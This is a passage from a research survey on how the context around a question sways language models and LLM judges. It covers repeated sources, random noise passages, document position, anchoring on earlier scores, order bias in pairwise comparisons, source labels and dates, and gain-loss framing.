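In all four models, splitting the text had more effect than quadrupling its length. A second set of questions gave the same result for three of the four. Extra headings and labels could have caused some of this effect, so a follow-up test used six slots in every prompt, kept the total length the same, and placed the text in either one slot or four. Splitting the text still increased its influence in all 16 comparisons.

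These are small models, and the size of the effect varied a good deal between them. A further test used invented products, with four texts of different genres restating one marketing brief. In that test, splitting the text had the opposite effect in some models. Still, the main result is relevant to ordinary retrieval systems, which may cut a long web page into chunks and put several of them in the context. Each chunk can then count as a separate source.

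### Is it a mistake to follow the majority?

Following the majority is sensible when the sources are independent. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. If k sources support "yes" and m support "no", the odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.7 / 0.3)^(k − m).

Three sources saying "yes" against one saying "no" give odds of about 5.4 to 1 for "yes", or a probability of 84%. If the three "yes" articles all copy the same press release, they count as one source against one, and the probability is 50%. The right conclusion therefore depends on where the passages came from as well as how many there are.

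Liu and colleagues point out that independence also depends on the claim, since two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate evidence for another. They prove that no method can always recover the number of independent sources from the text alone, because two collections with identical wording can have different origins. A model that has only the passages therefore can't avoid some overcounting. A retrieval system may have more information, such as each page's publisher and date, and can pass it to the model or remove duplicates.

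Models fail more clearly on GroupQA's paraphrases, which repeat the content of one document in a way that a careful reader could notice. Such a reader might reasonably give ten matching accounts a little more weight than one, since ten people could have reached the same account separately. It is much harder to justify giving the paraphrases more weight than an equally long list of distinct, relevant documents that support the same answer.

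Other work from 2026 suggests that repetition does not always have this advantage. Liu and colleagues report that Ross and colleagues found that duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy on questions about invented facts, while diverse documents improved it a lot. Liu and colleagues also summarize *Whose Facts Win?*, in which Schuster and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that repetition could reverse their preference for more credible sources. These results can all be true, because Ross and colleagues measured whether answers were right, while Naphade measured whether they changed. Repetition may be effective at changing a model's answers without making them more accurate.

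The calculation above assumes that there is a correct answer which each source has some chance of getting right, so it does not apply to most of the MillStone issues. On whether to take down a statue, for example, three arguments may raise different considerations or repeat the same one, and a single strong argument on the other side can reasonably outweigh them. If a model follows the larger group in such cases, the process that selected the arguments determines its verdict.

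### The rise and fall of helpful noise

Passages that support neither side can also affect an answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random Wikipedia passages could make answers more accurate. When Llama 2 had four retrieved passages, filling the remaining space with random ones raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. This increase of about 7 percentage points is the source of the paper's widely quoted gain of "up to 35%", which is relative to the original accuracy. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped.

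Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that, without random text in the context, attention may collapse onto too few tokens and degrade the output, but they did not fully explain the effect. Because related passages that lacked the answer lowered accuracy, they recommended retrieving only three to five passages and filling the rest of the context with random text.

*The Powerless Noise* reproduced the gains from random passages and traced them largely to how the test was set up. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and gave the model a code to write if it found no answer, and the test cut off every output after 15 tokens. Many wrong answers were incomplete sentences, refusals or blank placeholders. In the most striking case, Llama 3 with only the gold document, 73.6% of outputs contained placeholder text and accuracy was 14.6%. Random passages made this failure less common, so they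 appeared to help the model find the answer.

The researchers then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed the five-token limit and the refusal code from the instructions. The table compares accuracy with the gold document alone and with 14 random passages placed before it.

| Model | Original set-up, gold only | Original set-up, 14 random added | Revised set-up, gold only | Revised set-up, 14 random added |
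|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

Under the revised set-up, every model did slightly worse when random passages were added. A second revised instruction gave much the same result, except that Qwen2.5 gained about 2 points. There is therefore little remaining support for the advice to pad a context with random passages.

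### Irrelevant text in current models

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, ran a similar test on newer models. They put 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four standard benchmarks, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. A few other changes were larger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

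Because gains and losses cancel in these averages, the researchers also averaged the size of the change on each question, ignoring its direction, and subtracted an estimate of the change due to noise. By this measure, GPT-5.5's accuracy shifted by an average of 1.4 to 4.9 points per question, depending on the benchmark. On the tenth of questions where its accuracy fell most, it lost between 4 and 12 points. Mistral Large 3 lost as much as 53 points on its worst tenth.

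Nothing about the questions predicted which ones would be affected. The shifts in accuracy were uncorrelated between models, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to shift than others. A model's uncertainty modestly predicted how much its accuracy on a question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall. The effect also appeared with random web pages and unrelated earlier conversations. It tended to grow with the length of the added text, and more reasoning reduced it but did not eliminate it.

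### More documents or a worse position?

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) tested the number of documents separately from the position of the gold document, the one containing the answer. They used 40 questions from the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* data and Gemma-3-4B, a small model. With the gold document always first, accuracy was 55.0% with 10 documents, 52.5% with 20 and 55.0% with 30. When they kept 20 documents but moved the gold document out of first place, accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 40.0%.

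The dip at 20 documents is one question out of 40. Moving the gold document lowered the score by five to eight questions, which is still a small number. The researchers also chose the first position for the other test because it had scored highest. Within these limits, position mattered more than the number of documents.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) found that other retrieved passages can make both open and closed models miss an answer even when the gold passage is in the context. The effect depends heavily on what those passages contain. In another test by Ghaffari and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B found a secret code every time among 400 sentences of unrelated filler. When one of only 50 distractors stated a different code in the same words, accuracy dropped to 67%, and with two such decoys it dropped to 33%.

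This result is better read as a conflict the model had no way to resolve than as extreme sensitivity to distraction, because nothing in the text marked which code was right. Guessing would give 50% with one decoy and 33% with two, close to what the model achieved. A fairer test used 300 records with the same format but different names, so the question identified the right one. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 88.9% correctly, compared with 100% when the other records were unrelated, and GPT-4.1 answered 96.7% correctly.

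The number of documents did matter in much larger collections. Ghaffari and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 questions that each required two paragraphs. It answered 65% exactly right with about 230 documents in the context and 57% with about 3,700. For 79 of the questions, a simple keyword search returned 16 documents that included both necessary paragraphs. On those questions, GPT-4.1 scored 70.9% with the 16 documents and 59.5% with the full set.

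## Does it matter which items stand next to each other?

Neighboring items often matter when a model gives ratings. The same document, code sample or answer can get a different score depending on what the model read or rated before it. Whether the score rises or falls varies between models and tasks.

Psychologists distinguish two ways that neighbouring items can change an item's rating. In a contrast effect, an item gets a higher rating after poor items and a lower one after good items. In an assimilation effect, its rating moves towards those of its neighbours. Suppose an LLM judge, a language model used to rate or compare texts, gives an essay 6 out of 10 when the context contains no other essay. If the same essay follows three weak essays that scored 2, 3 and 2, a score of 7 would show contrast and a score of 4 would show assimilation.

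Either shift is an error if the score should describe the essay alone, but not if the aim is to grade on a curve. An experimenter can measure the shift by changing an item's neighbours while keeping the item and its place in the list fixed. Comparing these scores with the item's score when rated alone shows which neighbours moved it.

### Documents rated in one batch

Some search engine developers have language models rate batches of documents for relevance to a query. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the first documents in a batch change the scores of the rest, an effect called threshold priming. They used ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and documents that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (an exact answer).

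Each batch ended with four or eight grade-2 documents, preceded by four or eight documents that were either all grade 3 or all grade 0. The table gives the average score of the grade-2 documents across the ten queries, for batches in which the two groups were the same size.

| Model | After 4 good documents | After 4 poor documents | After 8 good documents | After 8 poor documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
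| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Seven of the eight comparisons showed a contrast effect, with the same documents scoring higher after poor ones. For GPT-4o with batches of 16, the difference was more than three quarters of a grade. Llama 2 70B showed a slight reversal in the longest batches, and the direction of its effect varied from query to query.

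Every batch included the earlier documents, so we can't tell whether good documents lowered the later scores or poor ones raised them. The models also wrote all their scores in one output, so their own earlier scores may have affected the later ones. Falk Scholer and colleagues found the same kind of contrast in human assessors in 2013. Chen and colleagues suggest rating the same documents in several random orders, but did not test any remedy.

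### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", reports a related test on twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 items in a fresh conversation and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. The earlier verdicts were all correct, and were either 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

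Each condition ran ten times. The most common answer differed from the one in the fresh conversation in 15.3% of cases (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Repeated answers in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time, so noise probably explains only a small part of these differences. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model had been unsure in the fresh conversation. GPT-5.2 shifted about half as much as the small GPT-4.1 Nano.

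Temkit describes the effect as assimilation, meaning that a history of mostly one answer makes that answer more likely in the next verdict. The paper's numbers don't fit that description well. Its bias score measures the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly-"no" and balanced histories, and of "yes" answers after mostly-"yes" histories. By that definition, the share of "yes" answers rose after every kind of history, by 11.3 points after mostly-"no" histories, 10.1 after balanced ones and 5.3 after mostly-"yes" ones.

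Another measurement supports this reading. In a fresh conversation about code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B gave "yes" probabilities of only 0.13 and 0.14, and both kinds of one-sided history raised them. When five "no" verdicts appeared among 45 balanced ones, the two models' answers to the same items shifted by 36 to 39 points. A fall in "yes" can't explain this shift, because its probability could drop by only about 14 points. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having any earlier verdicts in the context. Their balance adds a weak contrast effect, since "yes" was about 5 points less common after a mostly-"yes" history than after a balanced one.

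Replacing the earlier verdicts with 50 trivia questions, such as what the capital of France is, cut the shift from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama. Length alone is therefore not the main cause. Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as 50.

Temkit also concludes that the position of the one-sided verdicts does not matter, because the result was the same whether five of them came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, came at the end or were spread through it. But the five may have had no effect in any position, since 50 balanced verdicts alone moved these two models by an average of 37.5 points, which is within the range that Temkit found with the five added.

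Judging each item in a fresh conversation removes the history altogether. Temkit also suggests alternating good and bad items, but this has little support. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, starting with the clearly good ones and ending with the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit interprets this rise as drift, but correct answers would also go from "yes" to "no" in that order. When good and bad items alternated, the overall shift away from the fresh-conversation answers was larger than in the good-to-bad order.

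### A previous score left in the prompt

When a text fails an automatic check, a system may revise it and return it to the judge with the old score attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how that score affects the judge. Eight judges rated 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The researchers then left the texts unchanged but added an attempt number, a note saying the text was a revision, and a previous score drawn at random from below 4.

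| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for every judge, though the change for Llama-3.1-8B and the two increases in pass rate could each be due to chance. With only 20 texts, even the large effects are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for Claude runs from −1.14 to −0.25.

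In psychology, anchoring is a pull towards a particular number, so an old score of 1 should lower the new score more than an old score of 3.9 does. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on a summary, where each extra point in the old score raised the new one by 0.27. On a piece of creative writing, its average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of the old score made almost no difference.

Every old score was also a failing one, so the judge may have marked the text down because it had apparently failed before, regardless of the exact score. That would be reasonable if the old score were genuine, but marking the text down for this reason defeats the purpose of a second, independent rating.

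Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two ways to counter the effect of the old score and its note, which had lowered GPT-4.1's rating of the summary by 0.43 points. When the prompt asked for a separate analysis of each criterion, the drop grew to 0.63. When the prompt told the judge to disregard the old score, the drop no longer depended on the size of that score, but it was still 0.46.

The warning worked better on labels. GPT-4.1 checked whether 219 items from messaging campaigns followed content rules, and a wrong earlier label in the prompt cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. Of another 222 items that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it.

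### Other answers shown to the judge

In some systems, several models read each other's answers before a judge rates the result. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked judges to rate the same final answer with and without six answers attributed to other people. The six answers were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly divided.

On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B tended to give higher ratings when the visible answers were correct and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

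Mistral's pattern looks like assimilation and the reverse looks like contrast, but a judge that gave a higher rating when all six visible answers were wrong may have accepted their mistake because six people seemed to share it. A model had written each rated answer after reading the same six answers, and it often adopted their mistake when all six were wrong. The analysis did not check whether the rated answer agreed with the visible ones.

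The four smaller judges were not good at recognizing correct answers without help. They gave known correct answers an average of 3.9 out of 5 and known wrong ones 2.3. When the prompt included the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.9 and 1.6. Guerra and colleagues did not test whether including it also makes judges less sensitive to the other answers.

### Which of two answers is better?

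Developers often have a judge compare two answers directly, because separate scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores were equal for 59.8% of 7,000 pairs of answers, while direct comparison produced a tie in only 3.9%.

In a direct comparison, though, one answer has to come first. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues in 2023, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues in 2024, were among the first to show that swapping the order of two answers can reverse the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them for Llama-3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

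Frontier models favour one position much less. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presented every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose the first answer exactly half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 points of half and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, while Qwen3-8B was 19.2 points away. Because this measure is an average, it can hide many verdicts that flip when the order changes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the multiple-choice answer options barely changed frontier models' accuracy.

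The favoured position also depends on the task. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked language model judges which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Among the pairs where GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it chose whichever text came first in 97% of the school-text pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs.

If swapping the order of a pair changes a judge's verdict, that is a sign that the verdict is unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping didn't change the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is about chance.

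### What does running both orders cost?

The usual remedy is to run both orders, accept the verdict if they agree, and count the pair as a tie if they don't. This doubles the number of calls and can produce many ties, as in *WARP* (2026), where Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46% of comparisons. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports pairs with conflicting verdicts separately, because averaging the two orders would hide which comparisons the judge could not resolve.

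Whether these ties matter depends on how far apart the two texts are in quality. Brocai and Becker use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and sets the probability that text i beats text j at

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

If the strengths differ by 0.2, the better text wins only 55% of the time, so even a good judge will often reverse its verdict. If they differ by 3, the better text wins 95% of the time, and a reversal is probably a real error. Such errors harm a ranking built from many comparisons much more than reversals between closely matched texts, which do little harm.

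Their results with 200 school texts fit this account. The table shows how often each judge kept its verdict after a swap, both for the quarter of pairs closest together in the teachers' ranking and for the quarter farthest apart. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers', where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Same verdict, closest pairs | Same verdict, farthest pairs | Correlation with teachers |
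|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma-3-4B changed its judgment on 91% of the closest pairs, yet its overall ranking was almost as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. It could not order the texts in the middle of the quality range. Failing to separate texts of similar quality is tolerable in a rough ranking of 200 texts, but it is a serious problem for someone choosing between two good answers or ranking leading models that perform about equally well.

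A tie also does not prove that two texts are equally good. Even among the pairs farthest apart in quality, the other five judges changed their verdicts when the order was swapped on 3% to 10% of the school texts and 5% to 16% of the essays. Running both orders and calling these pairs ties discards a difference that people can recognize.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) draws the same distinction between calibrated ties, where people also see little or no difference, and ties that occur despite a real gap in quality. It studied a different remedy, instructing judges to ignore citations and similar presentation features, so its figures don't measure what is lost by running both orders. They do show how correcting for bias can reduce resolution.

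In 100 of the pairs, both answers were correct but one left out some of the supporting evidence. Both human annotators preferred the fuller answer in 91 of these pairs. Under a fairly strict instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the fuller answer in 71.5% of comparisons and declared a tie in the rest. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose it in only 2%, but that instruction required a tie whenever the final answers matched. On another 100 pairs with smaller differences, the annotators also mostly saw ties, so the judges' ties there were reasonable.

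Judging the answers in both orders also leaves other biases in place. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), combining the verdicts from both orders left accuracy at 61%, because the judges still favoured longer answers.

### The sentences around a change

Neighbours also matter inside a single document. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of documents that were identical except for one sentence, where they had inserted "not", swapped "and" and "or", or replaced a name. The judges scored each pair's similarity in meaning from 0 to 100.

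The researchers varied how many sentences came before and after the altered one, up to nine on each side. When the altered sentence was in the first half of the document, GPT-4o deducted up to 5.3 points more and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points more. This happened even in documents of five sentences or fewer, so the effect does not depend on a long context. For the other five judges (three GPT-5.6 models, Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.7 Flash), the difference was at most about one point.

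The surrounding text had a more consistent effect. When the researchers replaced it in both documents of a pair with sentences from an unrelated article, similarity scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of judge and type of change. The largest rise was 9.7 points, for Gemma 4 when the change was an inserted "not". The statement that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway conflicts with an article about O'Hare, but it contradicts nothing in an article about a film. It may be sensible to penalize the change more in the first case, because it does more damage to what a reader learns from the document as a whole.

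The position effect is less reliable, because it depended on the instructions and the surrounding text. The standard prompt described what each range of scores meant. Without those descriptions, Gemma 4's extra penalty for an early "not" fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. With unrelated surroundings, the effect reversed in GPT-4o for two of the three types of change, so later changes lowered the score more than early ones.

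### Relevant facts close together or far apart

When a model needs several facts from one context, the distance between them can also affect how well it uses them. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) placed ten relevant pieces of information in a context of about 32,000 tokens. The arrangements ranged from all ten next to each other to all ten spread evenly, roughly 3,500 tokens apart. They randomized the starting point so that position in the context would not explain the results.

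The researchers tested nine models from 2024 on finding rows in a large table. They also tested the three commercial models on finding relevant Wikipedia passages and writing code from a manual. On the table and Wikipedia tasks, the share of relevant items found dropped sharply when small gaps separated the items, then declined more slowly as the gaps grew. On the coding task, which is the closest of the three to combining facts, performance varied by 20% to 30% depending on the spacing.

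Increasing the Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 14 billion parameters substantially reduced their weakness with information in the middle of the context, but even the 72-billion-parameter model lost accuracy when the relevant rows were far apart. Putting the question before the table helped much more than putting it only at the end.

Tian and colleagues could not explain the effect. Perhaps a model that has found one relevant row can continue to the next if the two are adjacent, but has to search again if they are not. Current models may do better on the simple searches. GPT-5.6 failed on the citation chains in Tran and Saparov's test, which shows that connecting many scattered facts is still hard in 2026, but the test did not vary the distance between the facts.

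## How strong is order compared with framing and source labels?

In the most direct comparison so far, the way a document was presented shifted a small model's answer about four times as much as the document's position did. That ratio comes from a single prompt wording, and both effects change with the wording. In the same experiment, order mattered most when the two documents had neutral titles and nearly identical sentences.

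### Separating order from everything else

Suppose a model must answer "Agile" or "Waterfall", two ways of running a project. One document recommends Agile, and another, labeled as a recent update, recommends Waterfall. The model answers "Waterfall" whichever document comes first. Order may still have changed the probability of that answer without changing the answer. Swapping the documents also can't show whether the model followed the label or simply prefers the word "Waterfall".

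Amanda Fitch of Google dealt with this in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* by swapping the labels as well as the documents, which gives four prompts for each pair of words. For each prompt, Fitch measured the model's preference as log-odds:

e = ln(probability of Waterfall / probability of Agile).

The unit is the nat. Zero means the two words are equally likely, and +1 means odds of 2.72 to 1 for Waterfall, or a probability of 73%. The table shows the four prompts with invented results.

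| Prompt | First document | Second document | Log-odds of Waterfall | Probability of Waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Older, says Agile | Recent, says Waterfall | 1.2 | 77% |
| e₂ | Recent, says Waterfall | Older, says Agile | 1.8 | 86% |
| e₃ | Older, says Waterfall | Recent, says Agile | −0.2 | 45% |
| e₄ | Recent, says Agile | Older, says Waterfall | −0.8 | 31% |

Waterfall has the "recent" label in the first two prompts and comes last in the first and fourth. Adding and subtracting the results therefore separates the influences:

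word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4 = 0.5

framing = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4 = 1.0

position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4 = −0.3

The model in this example slightly favours the word "Waterfall" and more strongly favours the "recent" label. The negative position value means that it also favours the first document. A fourth combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, checks the design. It should be close to zero, and here it is exactly zero.

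These values are half-effects, meaning each is half the full difference in log-odds. The log-odds of Waterfall average 1.5 when it has the "recent" label and −0.5 when it doesn't, a difference of 2.0 nats, so the framing value is 1.0.

In a pilot without this balancing, word preference alone created a false swing of 1.58 nats, about three times the full swing later measured for position. The paper's figure of six times is higher because it compares the full false swing with half of the position swing.

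### Which was stronger in Gemma 4?

Fitch ran the design on Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model, with 13 word pairs and ten versions of the prompt. In the version with the cleanest checks, one document was titled as an official guideline and called its answer the required configuration "per official guidelines". The other was titled as a team update and called its answer "newly updated" and "effective now".

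Framing had a half-effect of 1.05 nats (95% interval 0.91 to 1.26), and position had a half-effect of 0.27 nats in favour of the first document (0.14 to 0.42). If the model were otherwise undecided, it would give a word a probability of 74% if the word were in the update and 26% if it were in the guideline. Moving the word from the second document to the first would raise its probability only from 43% to 57%.

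In this test, Gemma tended to favor the text labeled as an update. The paper warns that the opposite could also happen, with an outdated document overriding an informal update because the document sounds more official.

The four-to-one ratio did not hold in a second version of the prompt, which put the answers into stock phrases such as "is Agile". Framing's effect was about half as large in that version, at roughly 0.5 nats, compared with 0.2 for position. Across all ten versions, the position effect varied fivefold, from 0.17 to 0.88 nats. It was largest when the titles were neutral, such as "Document A", and the two texts were identical except for the answer. In that case, it was nearly as large as the strongest framing effect.

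The evidence that an authoritative title consistently weakens primacy is weak, although Fitch concludes that it does. Such titles reduced primacy from 0.88 to 0.57 nats when the identical texts avoided the stock phrases. With the phrases included, primacy rose from 0.49 to 0.68 nats, an increase that could be due to chance.

The experiment used one model, only words from project management, and documents about a sentence long. In the comparison of framing with position, the title and the sentence below it changed together, so Fitch can't separate their effects. The other eight versions had neutral sentences. Four of them had the official and update titles, but the effect of the label was never more than about 15% of 1.05 nats, so most of the framing effect may have come from the sentences.

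### Sounding credible and being labelled credible

An earlier study found that how trustworthy a text sounded had little influence on models' judgments. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models from 2023 two web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They tested both orders and counted how often each passage won. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect or made a passage win less often. Adding a sentence to identify the question the passage was about made it win substantially more often.

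Wan and colleagues did not show the models each page's address or publication date. Their result is about style, which a reader has to interpret, and not about explicit labels giving the author or date.

Models respond to source labels. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. They measured how far the probability of an answer moved when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Nearly all the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

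Whether a table has a source can matter more than which source it is. For Gemma-3-4B, a government label moved the probability by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by 3.4 points when it came from a social media user.

Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so position does not explain these source preferences. Models with a stronger position bias tended to have weaker source preferences, but the correlation was modest (−0.4) and based on 13 models. The reversal caused by repetition, described earlier, did not depend on extra sources. Showing the same social media user's table twice shifted preferences by 30 points on average, while naming a second user above a single copy of the table shifted them by 6.

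Dates also work as labels. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), seven models from 2023 and 2024 ranked 100 passages by relevance to a question. The researchers then added invented publication dates, one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and question set. Larger models were generally less affected.

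This measure exaggerates the effect. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in another passage would make the top ten look newer, even if the model ignored the dates. In a more direct test, Fang and colleagues took pairs of equally relevant passages and added a 1980 date to the one a model had preferred and a 2025 date to the other. They then asked the model to choose again, with the passages in the same order. This reversed 25% of the choices in the most affected model. Some of those choices may have been so close that any added text would have changed them.

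### Lives saved and lives lost

Framing can also change a judgment without any label. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option, although both save 200 people on average. When the same options were worded as 400 people dying for certain, or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most people chose the gamble. This is gain and loss framing, which describes the same outcomes in terms of either what is kept or what is lost.

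In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this on models that answered without reasoning first. They wrote scenarios about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each with a gain version and a loss version, and randomized the order of the options. In some runs, the model could read two to four short cards with information about the options, such as their cost and reliability, before answering.

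The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings with and without cards. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
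| Qwen3-235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, every model was more willing to gamble when the prompt described the outcomes as losses. Adding cards usually narrowed the gap, but this doesn't show the models became less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, so they may have pushed the models towards the safe option. Each set of cards also described the outcomes both as gains and as losses.

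Rewording a scenario while keeping its numbers and its gain or loss frame also changed the no-card gap, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the disease scenario worded as deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may recognize the famous problem or respond to the mention of death. They also note that the gain and loss versions may not be exactly equivalent, because "200 people are saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400.

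### Does reasoning protect against framing?

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models to choose between simple gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100, and varied the order of the options and their framing as gains or losses. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to either change and mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were sensitive to both. The 360 people who took the same test were less influenced by framing than the conversational models.

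The difference probably comes from training, since open models trained for mathematical reasoning behaved differently from closely related models without that training. But Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, and each included amounts and probabilities that a model could multiply.

Reasoning models did respond to framing when asked for advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. In each scenario, seven models advised whether to take some action, given either its chance of success (for example, 60%) or its chance of failure (40%). They could answer yes, no or uncertain.

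The answer differed between the success and failure wordings in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. Most changes were from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording.

Noise explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers differed 34.3% of the time between wordings and 7.1% of the time between repeats of the same wording.

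Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results disagree. A more likely reason is that the advice scenarios rarely gave a value for each outcome. Without those values, a model can't calculate an answer and has to decide what chance of a good outcome is high enough. The "uncertain" option also reveals small shifts that a choice between two gambles would hide.

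Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities in the prompt cut the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the noise floor. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself still left 22.8% of answers changed.

### The task around the question

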